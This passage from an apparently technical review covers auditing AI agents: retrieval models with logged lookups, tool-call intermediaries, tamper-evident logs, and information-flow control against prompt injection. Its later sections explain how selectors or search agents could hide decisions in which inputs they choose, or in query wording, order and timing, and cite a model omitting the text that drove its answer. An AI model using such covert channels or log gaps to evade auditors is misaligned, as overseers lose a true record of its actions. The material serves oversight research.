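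To make the hidden state usable for searching, Feldman and colleagues had an annotator write a question for each marked fact in the training text. Training then adds a second penalty to the masked loss. For a fact vector fᵢ and the question vectors q₁ to q_B in the same batch, it is

− log [ exp(fᵢ·qᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ·qₖ / τ) ]

The dot product fᵢ·qᵢ is large when the vectors fᵢ and qᵢ point the same way, and the constant τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The penalty falls as a fact's vector moves towards that of its own question and away from those of other questions. A second term swaps the roles of facts and questions.

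The questions are used only for training. For comparison, Feldman and colleagues also built a version that writes its question in plain language before each lookup. The table gives scores for models with 360 million parameters, trained mainly on educational web pages. TriviaQA, PopQA and SimpleQA Verified are sets of factual questions, and the PopQA scores here cover only questions about obscure subjects.

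| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary twin | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| Written questions | 15.4 | 43.2 | 7.5 | 38.5 | 25.0 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM, database off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

On SimpleQA Verified, Co-LMLM did about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, two much larger commercial models, now outdated, whose scores on this test reflect what they have memorised. It also beat a rebuilt version of the original LMLM, scoring 21.2 against 5.6 on the same test when both were trained on Wikipedia. The unreadable request thus makes the model much more accurate. It is also faster to form, taking about 2 milliseconds, compared with 29 for writing out a question.

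The auditor can still read the retrieved text, which is the more important half of the record because the vector affects the rest of the answer only through that text. The text also has a source and can be corrected or deleted. But the auditor can't read the request, which makes a wrong result harder to explain. For example, when asked who directed *The Photo*, the model retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then a description of a photographic magazine. The auditor has to guess whether the request was wrong or the search returned the wrong entry, which a written request would show.

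Such cases are common. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA answers and found 45 errors. In 32 of them the lookup returned the wrong text, in 12 the model never made the lookup it needed, and in only one the model had the right text but failed to use it. The training method might partly help, because it places each request near the vector of a matching question. An auditor could encode a list of candidate questions and see which is closest to the request. The closest match would be a plausible reading of the request, but not a certain one, because a hidden state can reflect anything in the preceding text.

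For the 12 missing lookups, the log contains nothing to interpret. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised the TriviaQA score from 36.9 to 43.3. On PopQA, it corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong. A developer who wants a fuller record could accept that trade-off, along with some irrelevant log entries.

### Adding lookups to a model that already knows the facts

Both designs require training a model from scratch, which is expensive at the size of current commercial models. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) instead starts from already trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and teaches them to query an existing database. One version uses YAGO, a general database with 109 million facts, and another uses PrimeKG, a biomedical one with about 4 million.

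KARLA gives each relation in the database its own token, so the model can't request a relation that doesn't exist. Like LMLM, it leaves returned values out of the training loss. In a tenth of the training lookups, the software returns a failure marker instead of a value, and the model learns to answer from its weights when a lookup fails. The marker stays in the output, so a reader can see that what follows did not come from the database.

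With lookups, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 80.9 percent of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 23.4 percent for the Qwen3 model without the extra training. When Crespin and colleagues made every lookup fail, it still answered 24.7 percent correctly. The training had taught the model to consult the database but had not removed the facts already in its weights. The absence of a lookup from a KARLA log therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the fact.

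Their next experiment is more encouraging. In an intervention test on the database, they replaced all the facts about each of 400 entities with those of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get the population and area of London. KARLA gave the altered answer to 96.1 percent of 1,072 questions, compared with 87.3 percent for the same base model with the altered facts in its prompt, as in RAG. For the best-known entities, where the weights presumably hold the strongest memories, the gap widened to 95.6 against 77.8 percent. So a model can have a fact in its weights and still follow the database almost every time. This gives an auditor good evidence that the model uses what it looks up, even though the auditor can't establish that the lookups are all it uses.

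However, this evidence covers only short questions with one stored answer. When a lookup has several answers, KARLA picks one at random. That works if the sentence needs any award Elvis Presley won. But if the pharmacist's agent requested the drugs that interact with simvastatin, it might receive one that is irrelevant to the patient. The log would accurately record the lookup, but the answer would be useless unless the model filled in clarithromycin from memory.

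### What stays in the weights

Some facts remain in the model because annotators miss them. Feldman and colleagues used another AI model to check their annotators' work on 25 Wikipedia articles and found that the annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts. The language model trains on missed facts in the ordinary way, so it may memorise them. Co-LMLM's Wikipedia database has about 240 million entries, so the same error rate would mean several million missed facts. Better annotators could reduce that number. A stricter approach is to leave sensitive text out of training altogether and provide it only through retrieval, as a 2024 system called SILO did with text that carried legal risk.

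Other knowledge stays in the model by design. Co-LMLM's instructions for its annotating model exclude anything an educated adult would know, such as that Paris is the capital of France or that digestion begins in the mouth. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues would put the name of Napoleon's mother in the database, but not the fact that he had one. This is sensible, since a log with an entry for every commonplace fact would be unreadable. But someone has to decide what counts as common knowledge, and that decision affects every log the model produces. A pharmacist, for example, might well consider it common knowledge that clarithromycin is an antibiotic.

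A model also needs some knowledge to make a lookup at all. Crespin and colleagues point out that population is an obvious thing to request about Paris, but it is far from obvious what to request about 9-hydroxyrisperidone. KARLA therefore adds a short description of each entity to the prompt. Without the descriptions, the smallest model's score on PopQA fell from 78.6 to 56.0 percent. Crespin and colleagues conclude that retrieval and stored knowledge are "entangled rather than substitutable". The descriptions also help an auditor, because they move some of this background knowledge into text that the software can log.

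Inference is the hardest thing to move out of the model's weights. Suppose a hospital deletes the entry for the interaction between simvastatin and clarithromycin, but keeps the entries stating that CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin and that clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4. A capable model could look up both and work out that the combination is dangerous. The log would contain both premises but not the inference drawn from them. If the model already had one premise in its weights, the log would contain only the other, and an auditor might not see how the answer followed from it. Neither Raeesi and Roed's audit nor KARLA covers questions that combine several facts. The models in these experiments are also far weaker reasoners than those that run today's agents, and a stronger reasoner can reconstruct more from the facts that remain.

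## Agents that reach the world only through recorded calls

Besides database lookups, a working agent makes calls to read files, query hospital systems and send messages. Some designers route all these calls through one intermediary, a program that checks each call against a set of rules and records it before it runs. Only the intermediary has the passwords and network connections, so the model can't reach these systems any other way.

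### One call from request to log entry

Suppose the pharmacist's agent needs the page on simvastatin and clarithromycin. The model writes a request that names a search tool and gives the two drugs as arguments. The intermediary pauses the agent and checks the request against its rules. One rule might limit the tool to the hospital's database, and another might forbid patient names in queries. This request breaks neither, so the intermediary logs it with the time and the result of the check, and runs the search. It then logs the full text of the page in a second entry and adds that text to the model's input. If the request had contained the patient's name, the intermediary would have refused it and logged the refusal.

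Logging the request before the call runs prevents a crash during the search from leaving a call that ran but has no entry. The entry will still be wrong if other software alters the call on its way to the tool. It can also leave out reads. If the agent asks to run a script that opens forty files, the log may contain only the call to run the script. To record those reads, the designer has to make the script go through the intermediary too.

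Checking each call takes little time. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, an intermediary from their own group that works with 14 agent frameworks. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of attack, applies the rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is small. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. The timing result is convincing, but the attack set is small and hand-picked, so the perfect score is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

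### How chained entries reveal an edit

A toy log with three entries shows how chaining works. Each letter has a value equal to its place in the alphabet, from 1 for a to 26 for z. An entry's fingerprint is the last two digits of a total, which is the sum of the entry's letters plus three times the previous entry's fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so its fingerprint is just the sum of its letters.

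| Entry | Content | Sum of letters | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint recomputed after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 2 | tenfold, later changed to "twofold" | 76, then 95 | 38 | 57 |
| 3 | answer | 80 | 94 | 51 |

If someone changes "tenfold" to "twofold", an auditor who recomputes the second fingerprint gets 57 instead of the logged 38. The editor could overwrite the 38 with 57, but then the third entry's fingerprint would no longer match. Recomputing the whole chain would make it consistent again, with a final fingerprint of 51, but anyone who had kept a copy of the original 94 elsewhere would notice the change. A digital signature on the entries would also expose the edit, because the editor can't produce a valid one without the private key. Finding two texts with the same fingerprint is easy with the toy function, but nobody knows a practical way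 to do it with the functions real systems use, such as SHA-256.

If the harness had also loaded a memory note about the patient between the first and second entries but written no entry for it, the fingerprints would still be 54, 38 and 94, and every check would succeed. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, since the software numbers only the entries it writes. Nian and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for whole phases of a run. If a log contains no approval step, a reader can't tell whether nobody gave approval or nobody recorded it. They suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be necessary, and count this among the unsolved measurement problems.

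A record kept by someone other than the agent can reveal some entries missing from the agent's log. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's system, the agent and each outside service record their own part of an interaction and link the records through a shared identifier. The service records the request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". If the hospital database has a record of a query and the agent's log doesn't, the auditor knows that the log is incomplete. This doesn't help with a memory note that the harness loads from its own disk, because no other party is involved.

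### The fields an auditor needs

Nian and colleagues base their framework on the verdict an auditor has to reach. The auditor must identify an action and its context, decide whether the action broke a rule, and assign responsibility, using evidence that others can trust. Each part of the verdict places a different requirement on the log, and these requirements give the framework its five dimensions. The examples of failure below concern an agent that emails customer data to the wrong person.

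| Dimension | What the auditor has to establish | A log that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Includes the email but not its text |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances | Omits that a rule blocked a first version and the agent tried again |
| Policy checkability | Whether it broke a rule | Has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who brought it about | Names the agent that sent the email but not the one that delegated the task |
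| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Sits in a table that administrators can edit without trace |

They grade integrity on four levels. At level 0 nothing protects the entries. At level 1 the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them together. Level 2 adds chained fingerprints, as in the toy log. At level 3 the entries carry digital signatures, and an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that produced them. Aegis reaches level 3. None of the levels guards against entries that were never recorded.

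For policy checkability they prove a short proposition. Let π be a rule, F_π the fields needed to check it, and S_π the steps whose entries could supply those fields, with at least one such step. Write F̂(s; L) for the fields about step s that the log L preserves. Then:

if some field f in F_π is absent from F̂(s; L) for every step s in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means that an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent complied. The result follows because a rule is, by definition, decidable only if the log's entries together contain every field the rule needs, and no entry contains f. So if a log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't check any rule that depends on approval, however many entries the log has.

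Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep, and its definition is somewhat too strict. For example, if emails leaving the hospital need approval, a message to a colleague inside the hospital complies whether or not anyone approved it. Yet under the proposition, the rule is still undecidable for that message. The practical advice still holds. A developer should list the rules first and derive the log's fields from them, because nobody can add a field to entries that already exist.

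The framework covers actions with outside effects and deliberately leaves out the model's internal states. An agent could therefore satisfy all five dimensions even if a reader couldn't tell from its log whether the interaction page had affected the answer.

Nian and colleagues also tried to estimate how far current software falls short. They ran their scanning tool on six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64 percent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They reason that software with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan did not measure the quality of any log. Also, only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier.

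A third experiment tested what an auditor can recover when the log is gone. A method from the same group has each agent in a team favour certain words according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical trace in its text. With four to six agents, an auditor who had the keys could assign between 82 and 87 percent of the tokens in the final output to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, a separate measure of attribution fell to between 21 and 24 percent, compared with at most about 4 percent for rival methods. The method can't replace an access record, because it shows which agent wrote a passage but not what that agent had read. All three experiments rely on the group's own tools, and nobody has yet combined them in a complete audit of one system.

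### Labels that travel with the data

The rules described so far apply to each call separately. But sending an email may be harmless or a breach of confidence, depending on where its text came from. Information-flow control attaches a label to every value and computes the label of anything derived from it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind at Microsoft, called FIDES. A label can list who may read a value and who may have contributed to it. When the agent combines two values x and y, the lists combine in opposite ways:

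readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

contributors(x, y) = contributors(x) ∪ contributors(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla can read a medication list, and Ben, Carla and Dev can read a doctor's note, only Ben and Carla can read a summary of both. Everyone who could have written either document counts as a possible contributor to the summary. Before the agent sends the summary, the intermediary checks that every recipient is allowed to read it.

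The designers mainly want to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. An auditor can use the same labels as a list of the sources that could have influenced a value.

Language models make labelling difficult because any part of the input can affect any part of the output. FIDES therefore gives a model's output the combined label of everything in its input. In an ordinary agent, one email from a stranger would then mark every later request as untrusted. If the rules required a trusted request for sending messages or moving money, the agent could do neither after reading that email.

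### Planning without reading the mail

FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. One of the tasks that Costa and colleagues work through is to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a messaging service:

1. The planning model requests the emails. FIDES stores their text under a variable name and gives the planner only the name.
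2. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise that variable. FIDES stores the summary under another name, with a label that marks it as untrusted.
3. The planner requests a Slack message to the colleague, with the second variable as its text. The intermediary checks the labels, inserts the summary and sends it.

An ordinary agent's log would contain a call that read the emails and a call that sent a message, but an auditor couldn't tell whether the emails had affected the choice of recipient. Here, the planner's input contained only the user's request and the variable names, so the emails' wording can't have affected that choice. The log also contains the text's full path from the emails to the summary to the message. It doesn't show which email shaped the summary, and a hidden instruction could still make the second model write a bad summary.

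For some tasks, the planner needs information from the data. For example, the user may want a calendar entry only if an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the second model's output to yes or no. The planner then receives only one bit of information from the emails, and the log can record it.

In one test, a banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if a transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the transactions' subject lines because outsiders write them. The planner treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the subject lines. An auditor can therefore use the log to rule out the subject lines as a reason for the decision, which leaves the amounts, the dates and the planner's own assumptions as possible reasons.

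CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from data even more strictly. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Untrusted data can change the value of a variable but not the program. An auditor can therefore read the intended path of all the data in the program, which was written before the agent read anything.

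### The cost in completed tasks

Most developers of these systems tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
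| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, rules off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, rules on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With them, none succeeded against either agent by the researchers' own count, which excluded cases they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. FIDES did better than the ordinary agent under the rules, except in travel, but it still failed a large share of the tasks.

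Some of the loss was due to the model, which confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel score from 41 to 68 percent. Other failures were intended, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. A better model can't remove these failures, because a bill the user wants paid and a forged bill reach the agent in the same way.

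CaMeL seems to interfere more with ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code to run on all of AgentDojo. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. The adaptation came from a competitor, so it may understate CaMeL's performance. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) also report, in *The LLMbda Calculus*, that turning on CaMeL's rules halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

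Newer designs try to recover some of this flexibility. The design in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) scores about the same as CaMeL on tasks, using a single agent loop with no separate planner. The system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model that reads untrusted text also call tools, and the labels limit which ones it can call. In that paper's tests on the Slack tasks, every model resisted all 105 attacks under both this system and CaMeL, even with the rules switched off. The benchmark's attacks may now be too weak to show what the rules add.

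Planning in advance is hardest when the agent operates a computer through its screen, since the planner can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a program with branches for everything it expected. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models working without this restriction. Misleading content on the screen could still steer it into the wrong branch. The log would then contain steps that the planner had approved, but that the agent took because of a false answer to a question such as whether a cookie banner was visible.

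### What a correct label proves

Labels are useful evidence only if the software assigns them correctly. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. In one, a program changes a variable only if a secret condition is true. If the condition is false, CaMeL leaves the variable labelled public, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. Computer scientists have known of this problem since the 1970s.

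Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents that avoids such gaps, and proved its central property with a computer-checked proof. The property is a form of noninterference. Let t stand for the trusted inputs of a run, u and u′ for any two versions of the untrusted inputs, and o for an output that carries a trusted label. Then, roughly:

P(o | t, u) = P(o | t, u′)

The untrusted text can't change the probability of any trusted output. The theorem uses probabilities because language models give varying answers, and it doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a run finishes. It holds for every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running.

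This has the same form as an intervention test, which edits a page and checks whether the answer changes, but the theorem covers all possible edits at once. It guarantees that a web page missing from a value's label did not influence the value, but a page in the label may or may not have influenced it.

The language also lets a programmer declare an untrusted value trusted, which real tasks often require. Each declaration is an explicit instruction in the program, so an auditor can find it and ask who approved it. On the banking tasks, an agent written in this language completed about as many as CaMeL did with its rules off, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

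### Rules and standards for agent logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It was due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the law's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

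*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) connects Article 12 to a broader kind of record. In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the complaint arrives months later. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, and who had approved it. An agent's access log depends on this information too, because nobody can repeat a call under the original conditions without knowing which model made it.

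A meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced guidance with contributions from researchers, companies and government institutes from 13 countries. Under the guidance, developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters and results, and reasoning traces that include rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. An intermediary can supply everything on this list except the reasoning traces. It cannot record how a page influenced a decision, so a developer would have to rely on what the model writes about its own reasoning.

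The proposal by Kuehlewind and Birkholz is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It defines four types of record, for conversations with users, actions, delegations of authority and changes in permission. The auditing service that signs the records should be independent of the agent, and a public append-only log can issue receipts showing that a record existed at a given time. The draft is not a standard, and its stated expiry date was 19 November 2026.

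### Influence inside the model

If every route into the agent passes through the intermediary and the log is intact, an auditor can tell what information reached the agent during a run. Labels can also rule out some sources of a particular decision, but they become imprecise within the model, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. Once the agent has read twenty pages into one conversation, everything it writes carries all twenty labels, so an auditor can't use them to tell which of those pages influenced a decision.

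One remedy, which Costa and colleagues attribute to earlier work, is to find the few passages that seem to matter and regenerate the answer from those alone, so that it can carry a shorter label. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) instead estimates influence from the content of what the agent read and did. Its method detected 37 of 40 cases in which a source had affected the agent's choices without the agent copying the source's text. But it raised a false alarm in all 14 control cases in which several sources covered the same topic. A pharmacist's agent that reads three pages about statins would be in the same situation.

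FIDES also doesn't restrict what the agent's sequence of calls reveals. Suppose the agent reads a patient's kidney results and, only if they are poor, searches for reduced doses. The query contains no patient data, but whoever runs the search engine could infer from the search that the results were poor. To prevent this, FIDES would have to block nearly all outside calls once the agent had read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

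Knowledge in a model's weights has no source label. If a second model receives the interaction page and replies "tenfold", the software labels the page as the reply's source, even if the figure came from the model's weights rather than the page.

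## Why the choice of inputs can itself carry a message

In a design with hard attention, whatever the selector drops can affect the reader only through the choice of what it keeps. If the selector is a capable model that sees the whole input, it could make the decision itself and pass it on through that choice. Researchers call this encoding. The reader would then respond to the choice, and the contents of the recorded pieces would have little to do with the decision.

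### Codes made of words and punctuation

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes perhaps the simplest code. An ordinary classifier reads a whole text and predicts whether it is positive or negative. The selector then passes on the first word if the prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The reader learns to reproduce the classifier's predictions, which only requires counting the words it receives.

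Suppose a film review begins "The plot drags", and the reader receives only "The plot" and answers "negative". The record of what it received is complete, and the reader can be as accurate as the classifier, but "The plot" gives no reason to think the film is bad.

An auditor would notice this code quickly, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised one. The selector passes on the three most positive words in the text if the classifier predicts "positive", and the three most negative if it predicts "negative". A record with "dull", "lifeless" and "worst" looks like a sensible explanation, but the classifier had already decided before those words were selected, and the record doesn't show how. A developer could also train a single network to imitate the classifier and selector together, which would remove the visible separate step.

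People also find it hard to work out a selector's rule from examples. Zheng and colleagues trained two selecting models on film reviews and replaced single words with near-synonyms. Even when the prediction stayed the same, the selection changed in 23 percent of cases for one model and 34 percent for the other. They also showed graduate students ten real decisions and asked them to match selections to the original and altered sentences. The students matched 45 of 80 pairs correctly, about what they would get by guessing. Unstable selections would make a code hard to spot, though they don't prove that a model uses one.

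The codes of Zheng and colleagues are thought experiments. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) looked for codes in trained models. They studied a 2016 design by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, which trains the selector and reader together for accuracy. In principle, such a pair could learn to select a full stop to signal a positive review and a comma to signal a negative one. Nearly every review contains both marks, so the selector could almost always use this code. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give almost the same example in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, and both papers call such selections degenerate.

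In an experiment on the appearance of beers, the 2016 design tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown" for a positive review and "yellow" for a negative one. Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector was using some colour words to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". The model was 76.4 percent accurate, compared with 82.3 percent for one that read the full text. This evidence is suggestive at best, because drinkers may prefer dark beers, which would make colour a genuine, if weak, reason for the label.

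Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found a clearer case, though by their own account a cherry-picked one. From a positive beer review, a model selected only a full stop. They explain how such a habit can start even when the training data contain no misleading patterns. Let T stand for a full stop and Y = 1 for a positive review, and suppose that half the reviews are positive. Full stops are equally common in both kinds, so:

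P(Y = 1 | T) = 0.5

But if an untrained selector happens to pick full stops slightly more often from positive reviews, then among the texts where it picks one:

P(Y = 1 | T, selector) > 0.5

The reader learns the slight association between selected full stops and positive reviews. The selector then benefits from picking full stops from positive reviews more often, which strengthens the association. A code can develop this way without anyone intending it.

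Liu and colleagues also trained a reader on a randomly selected tenth of each review. It reached about 95 percent accuracy in training, while a reader trained on full reviews reached only about 58 percent on the same fragments. They conclude that the first reader had learned meaningless patterns. But it did poorly on new reviews, so it may have memorised the training set, which would not require a code.

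### What the best-scoring selector does

Under one common training objective, encoding is actually the best strategy. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved two lemmas about selectors and readers that train together to maximise

E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s) ]

Here x is an input with D features, such as pixels or words, and y is its correct class out of K. The list s contains a 1 for each selected feature and a 0 for each of the rest, and m(x, s) is the input with the unselected features masked. The first term rewards the reader for giving the correct class a high probability q. R is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features, and λ sets its weight.

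The first lemma assumes that the input fully determines the class and that there are at least as many features as classes (K ≤ D). Under these assumptions, the best-scoring pair of selector and reader selects at most one feature from each input. The selector can work out the class from the full input. Because K ≤ D, it can assign a different feature to each class, and the reader can learn which feature stands for which class. For three classes, selecting feature 1 could mean "cat", feature 2 "dog" and feature 3 "horse", whatever values those features have. The reader then makes no errors, and any pair that selects more features incurs a higher penalty.

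A related lemma covers classes that the input leaves uncertain. The selector can then signal a whole forecast, such as "70 percent cat, 30 percent dog". If it may have to choose among N different forecasts, it needs to select at most J features, where J is the smallest number with

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, J) ≥ N

and C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D.

These proofs assume that both networks are flexible enough to learn the code, and they don't predict how a pair will behave if its training stops far short of the optimum. But Jethani and colleagues show that a real pair can come close to the optimum. They trained L2X, a published method of this type, on handwritten digits and let the selector pass the reader only one of each image's 784 pixels. The reader identified the digit with 96.0 percent accuracy. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits that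 well, so the reader must have relied on the pixel's position.

The second lemma concerns features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call them control flow features. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, a heart scan would help predict the risk of death. If troponin is normal, the cause of the pain may lie elsewhere, and a chest X-ray might be more informative.

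The lemma assumes that the correct prediction follows a decision tree with a different set of features at the end of each branch. Suppose one selector passes on the troponin value and the relevant image, while another passes on only the image. The second selector's reader can infer the branch from the type of image, so it predicts equally well, and the penalty is smaller. The best-scoring selector therefore never includes troponin. An auditor would see a heart scan in one record and an X-ray in another, but not the troponin value that determined which image was passed on.

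In practice, methods often left out the feature that determined the branch, but not always. Jethani and colleagues built three artificial datasets in which one feature's only role was to determine the branch. Three jointly trained methods selected that feature in 24 to 62 percent of cases. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training or, for L2X, to a fixed quota large enough to include the feature without penalty.

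### How much ten patches could carry

The game agent of Tang and colleagues selects 10 of 529 image patches in each frame. The number of possible selections is

C(529, 10) = 529! / (10! × 519!) ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁰

so a selection can carry up to log₂ C(529, 10) ≈ 68.6 bits. The controller, which is this agent's reader, receives the patches in order of rank. That order could add log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits, for a total of about 90. In DoomTakeCover the agent chooses between moving left, moving right and staying put, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The selection without its order thus has room for the decision more than forty times over. CarRacing needs more, because steering, acceleration and braking vary continuously, but a hundred levels of each would still take only about 20 bits.

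These figures are upper bounds, and this selector can probably use very little of the capacity. It has only 1,184 parameters and applies the same weights to every patch. Tang and colleagues also gave it no information about where a patch is, so it can't follow a rule such as "to signal a move to the left, keep the top left corner" unless that corner looks different from everything else. It also has no memory, so it can't compare frames to work out which way a fireball is flying. The controller has to make any decision that depends on earlier frames.

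The selector could still use a crude code. Keeping or dropping a patch of the Doom status panel could carry one bit, and the agents that drove amid random noise apparently conveyed where the road was without selecting it. The selector probably doesn't make the whole decision. Its choices could plausibly carry some information that a viewer of the patches would miss, though nobody appears to have measured how much.

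The lemmas also don't show whether this agent's selections carry a message, because they concern labelled examples and a penalty for each selected feature, whereas the patch agent always selects ten patches and learned from game scores. Larger designs don't share the limits on its selector. For example, the selector in the web agent FocusAgent is a language model that could work out the next click itself, and it has very many sets of lines to choose from. No experiment has shown that it signals anything through its choice of lines, and a learned code is less likely because it was not trained together with the acting model.

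### A test for encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned these scattered examples into a general definition. Let v be the set of features that the selector chose, a their values, and E = 1 the event that it chose exactly this set. The selection encodes if, for more than a negligible share of inputs, the label y still depends on E once the values are known. In the simplest case this means

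P(y | values a, E = 1) ≠ P(y | values a)

Suppose a selector displays a patient's height when the full file suggests pneumonia and the patient's hair colour when it suggests a cold. A height of 180 centimetres reveals almost nothing about pneumonia, but the selector's choice to display it reveals the diagnosis, so the two probabilities differ. The definition also covers the troponin case, since a heart scan chosen because of an abnormal blood test carries more information than the same scan alone.

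If a selection doesn't encode, everything you can learn about the label from the record is in the chosen values. Puli and colleagues describe this property as "what you see is what you get".

They also tested Llama 3, a language model well behind current ones. Each review described a day and a film with one adjective each, as in "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", and ended with either "That is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt told the model to predict the opinion of the film and list the words that mattered, including every word on which it had based its selection. On more than 70 percent of the reviews, it listed the correct adjective but left out the ending, even though the ending determined which adjective was correct.

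This is the troponin problem in a language model. Llama 3 had read the whole review and the list was its own account of what mattered, so this isn't quite a test of an access record. But Llama 3 made the omission without any training for brevity, and despite an instruction that should have prevented it.

### Search queries as a channel

An agent that searches the web also chooses its inputs, and that choice can carry a message. Suppose a search returns ten results and the pharmacist's agent opens three. It can choose them in C(10, 3) = 120 ways, enough to encode 6.9 bits, or in 720 ways (9.5 bits) if the order counts. Encoding whether to warn against a combination of drugs takes only one bit. The agent could also encode that bit in the wording of a query, for example by which drug it names first, or in a pause before a call if the software passes on the times of calls.

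The experiments described above show that small selectors and readers can develop codes when they train together, and that a language model can omit the text that influenced its choice. They don't show that any search agent hides a decision in the wording, order or timing of its queries.

There is also reason to doubt that most agents would develop such a code. In an ordinary agent, one model writes the queries and later reads the results, with its earlier reasoning still in its input. If it has already decided, it can write the decision in plain words. A code would be useful mainly in a split design, where one model searches and another answers from the retrieved pages alone. The risk is probably highest if a developer trains the two together and penalizes them for each search, because that training objective resembles the one in the lemmas.

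Reasons missing from the log seem a more realistic problem, and they require no code. Suppose the agent recalls from its weights that clarithromycin is dangerous with simvastatin, so it searches only for alternative antibiotics. The log contains a page about azithromycin, and the answer recommends that drug. The page did influence the answer, but the fact that ruled out clarithromycin, which played the same role as the troponin value, appears nowhere in the log.

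Designers of split systems could narrow the channel by having the harness put queries into a standard form, sort the retrieved pages alphabetically and withhold the times. An auditor could shuffle the order or reword the queries while keeping the pages the same. If the answer changed, that would suggest that something other than the pages' contents had influenced it, although language models can be sensitive to order even when it carries no hidden message. None of these steps would recover the missing fact about clarithromycin.

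### Readers that can't learn the code

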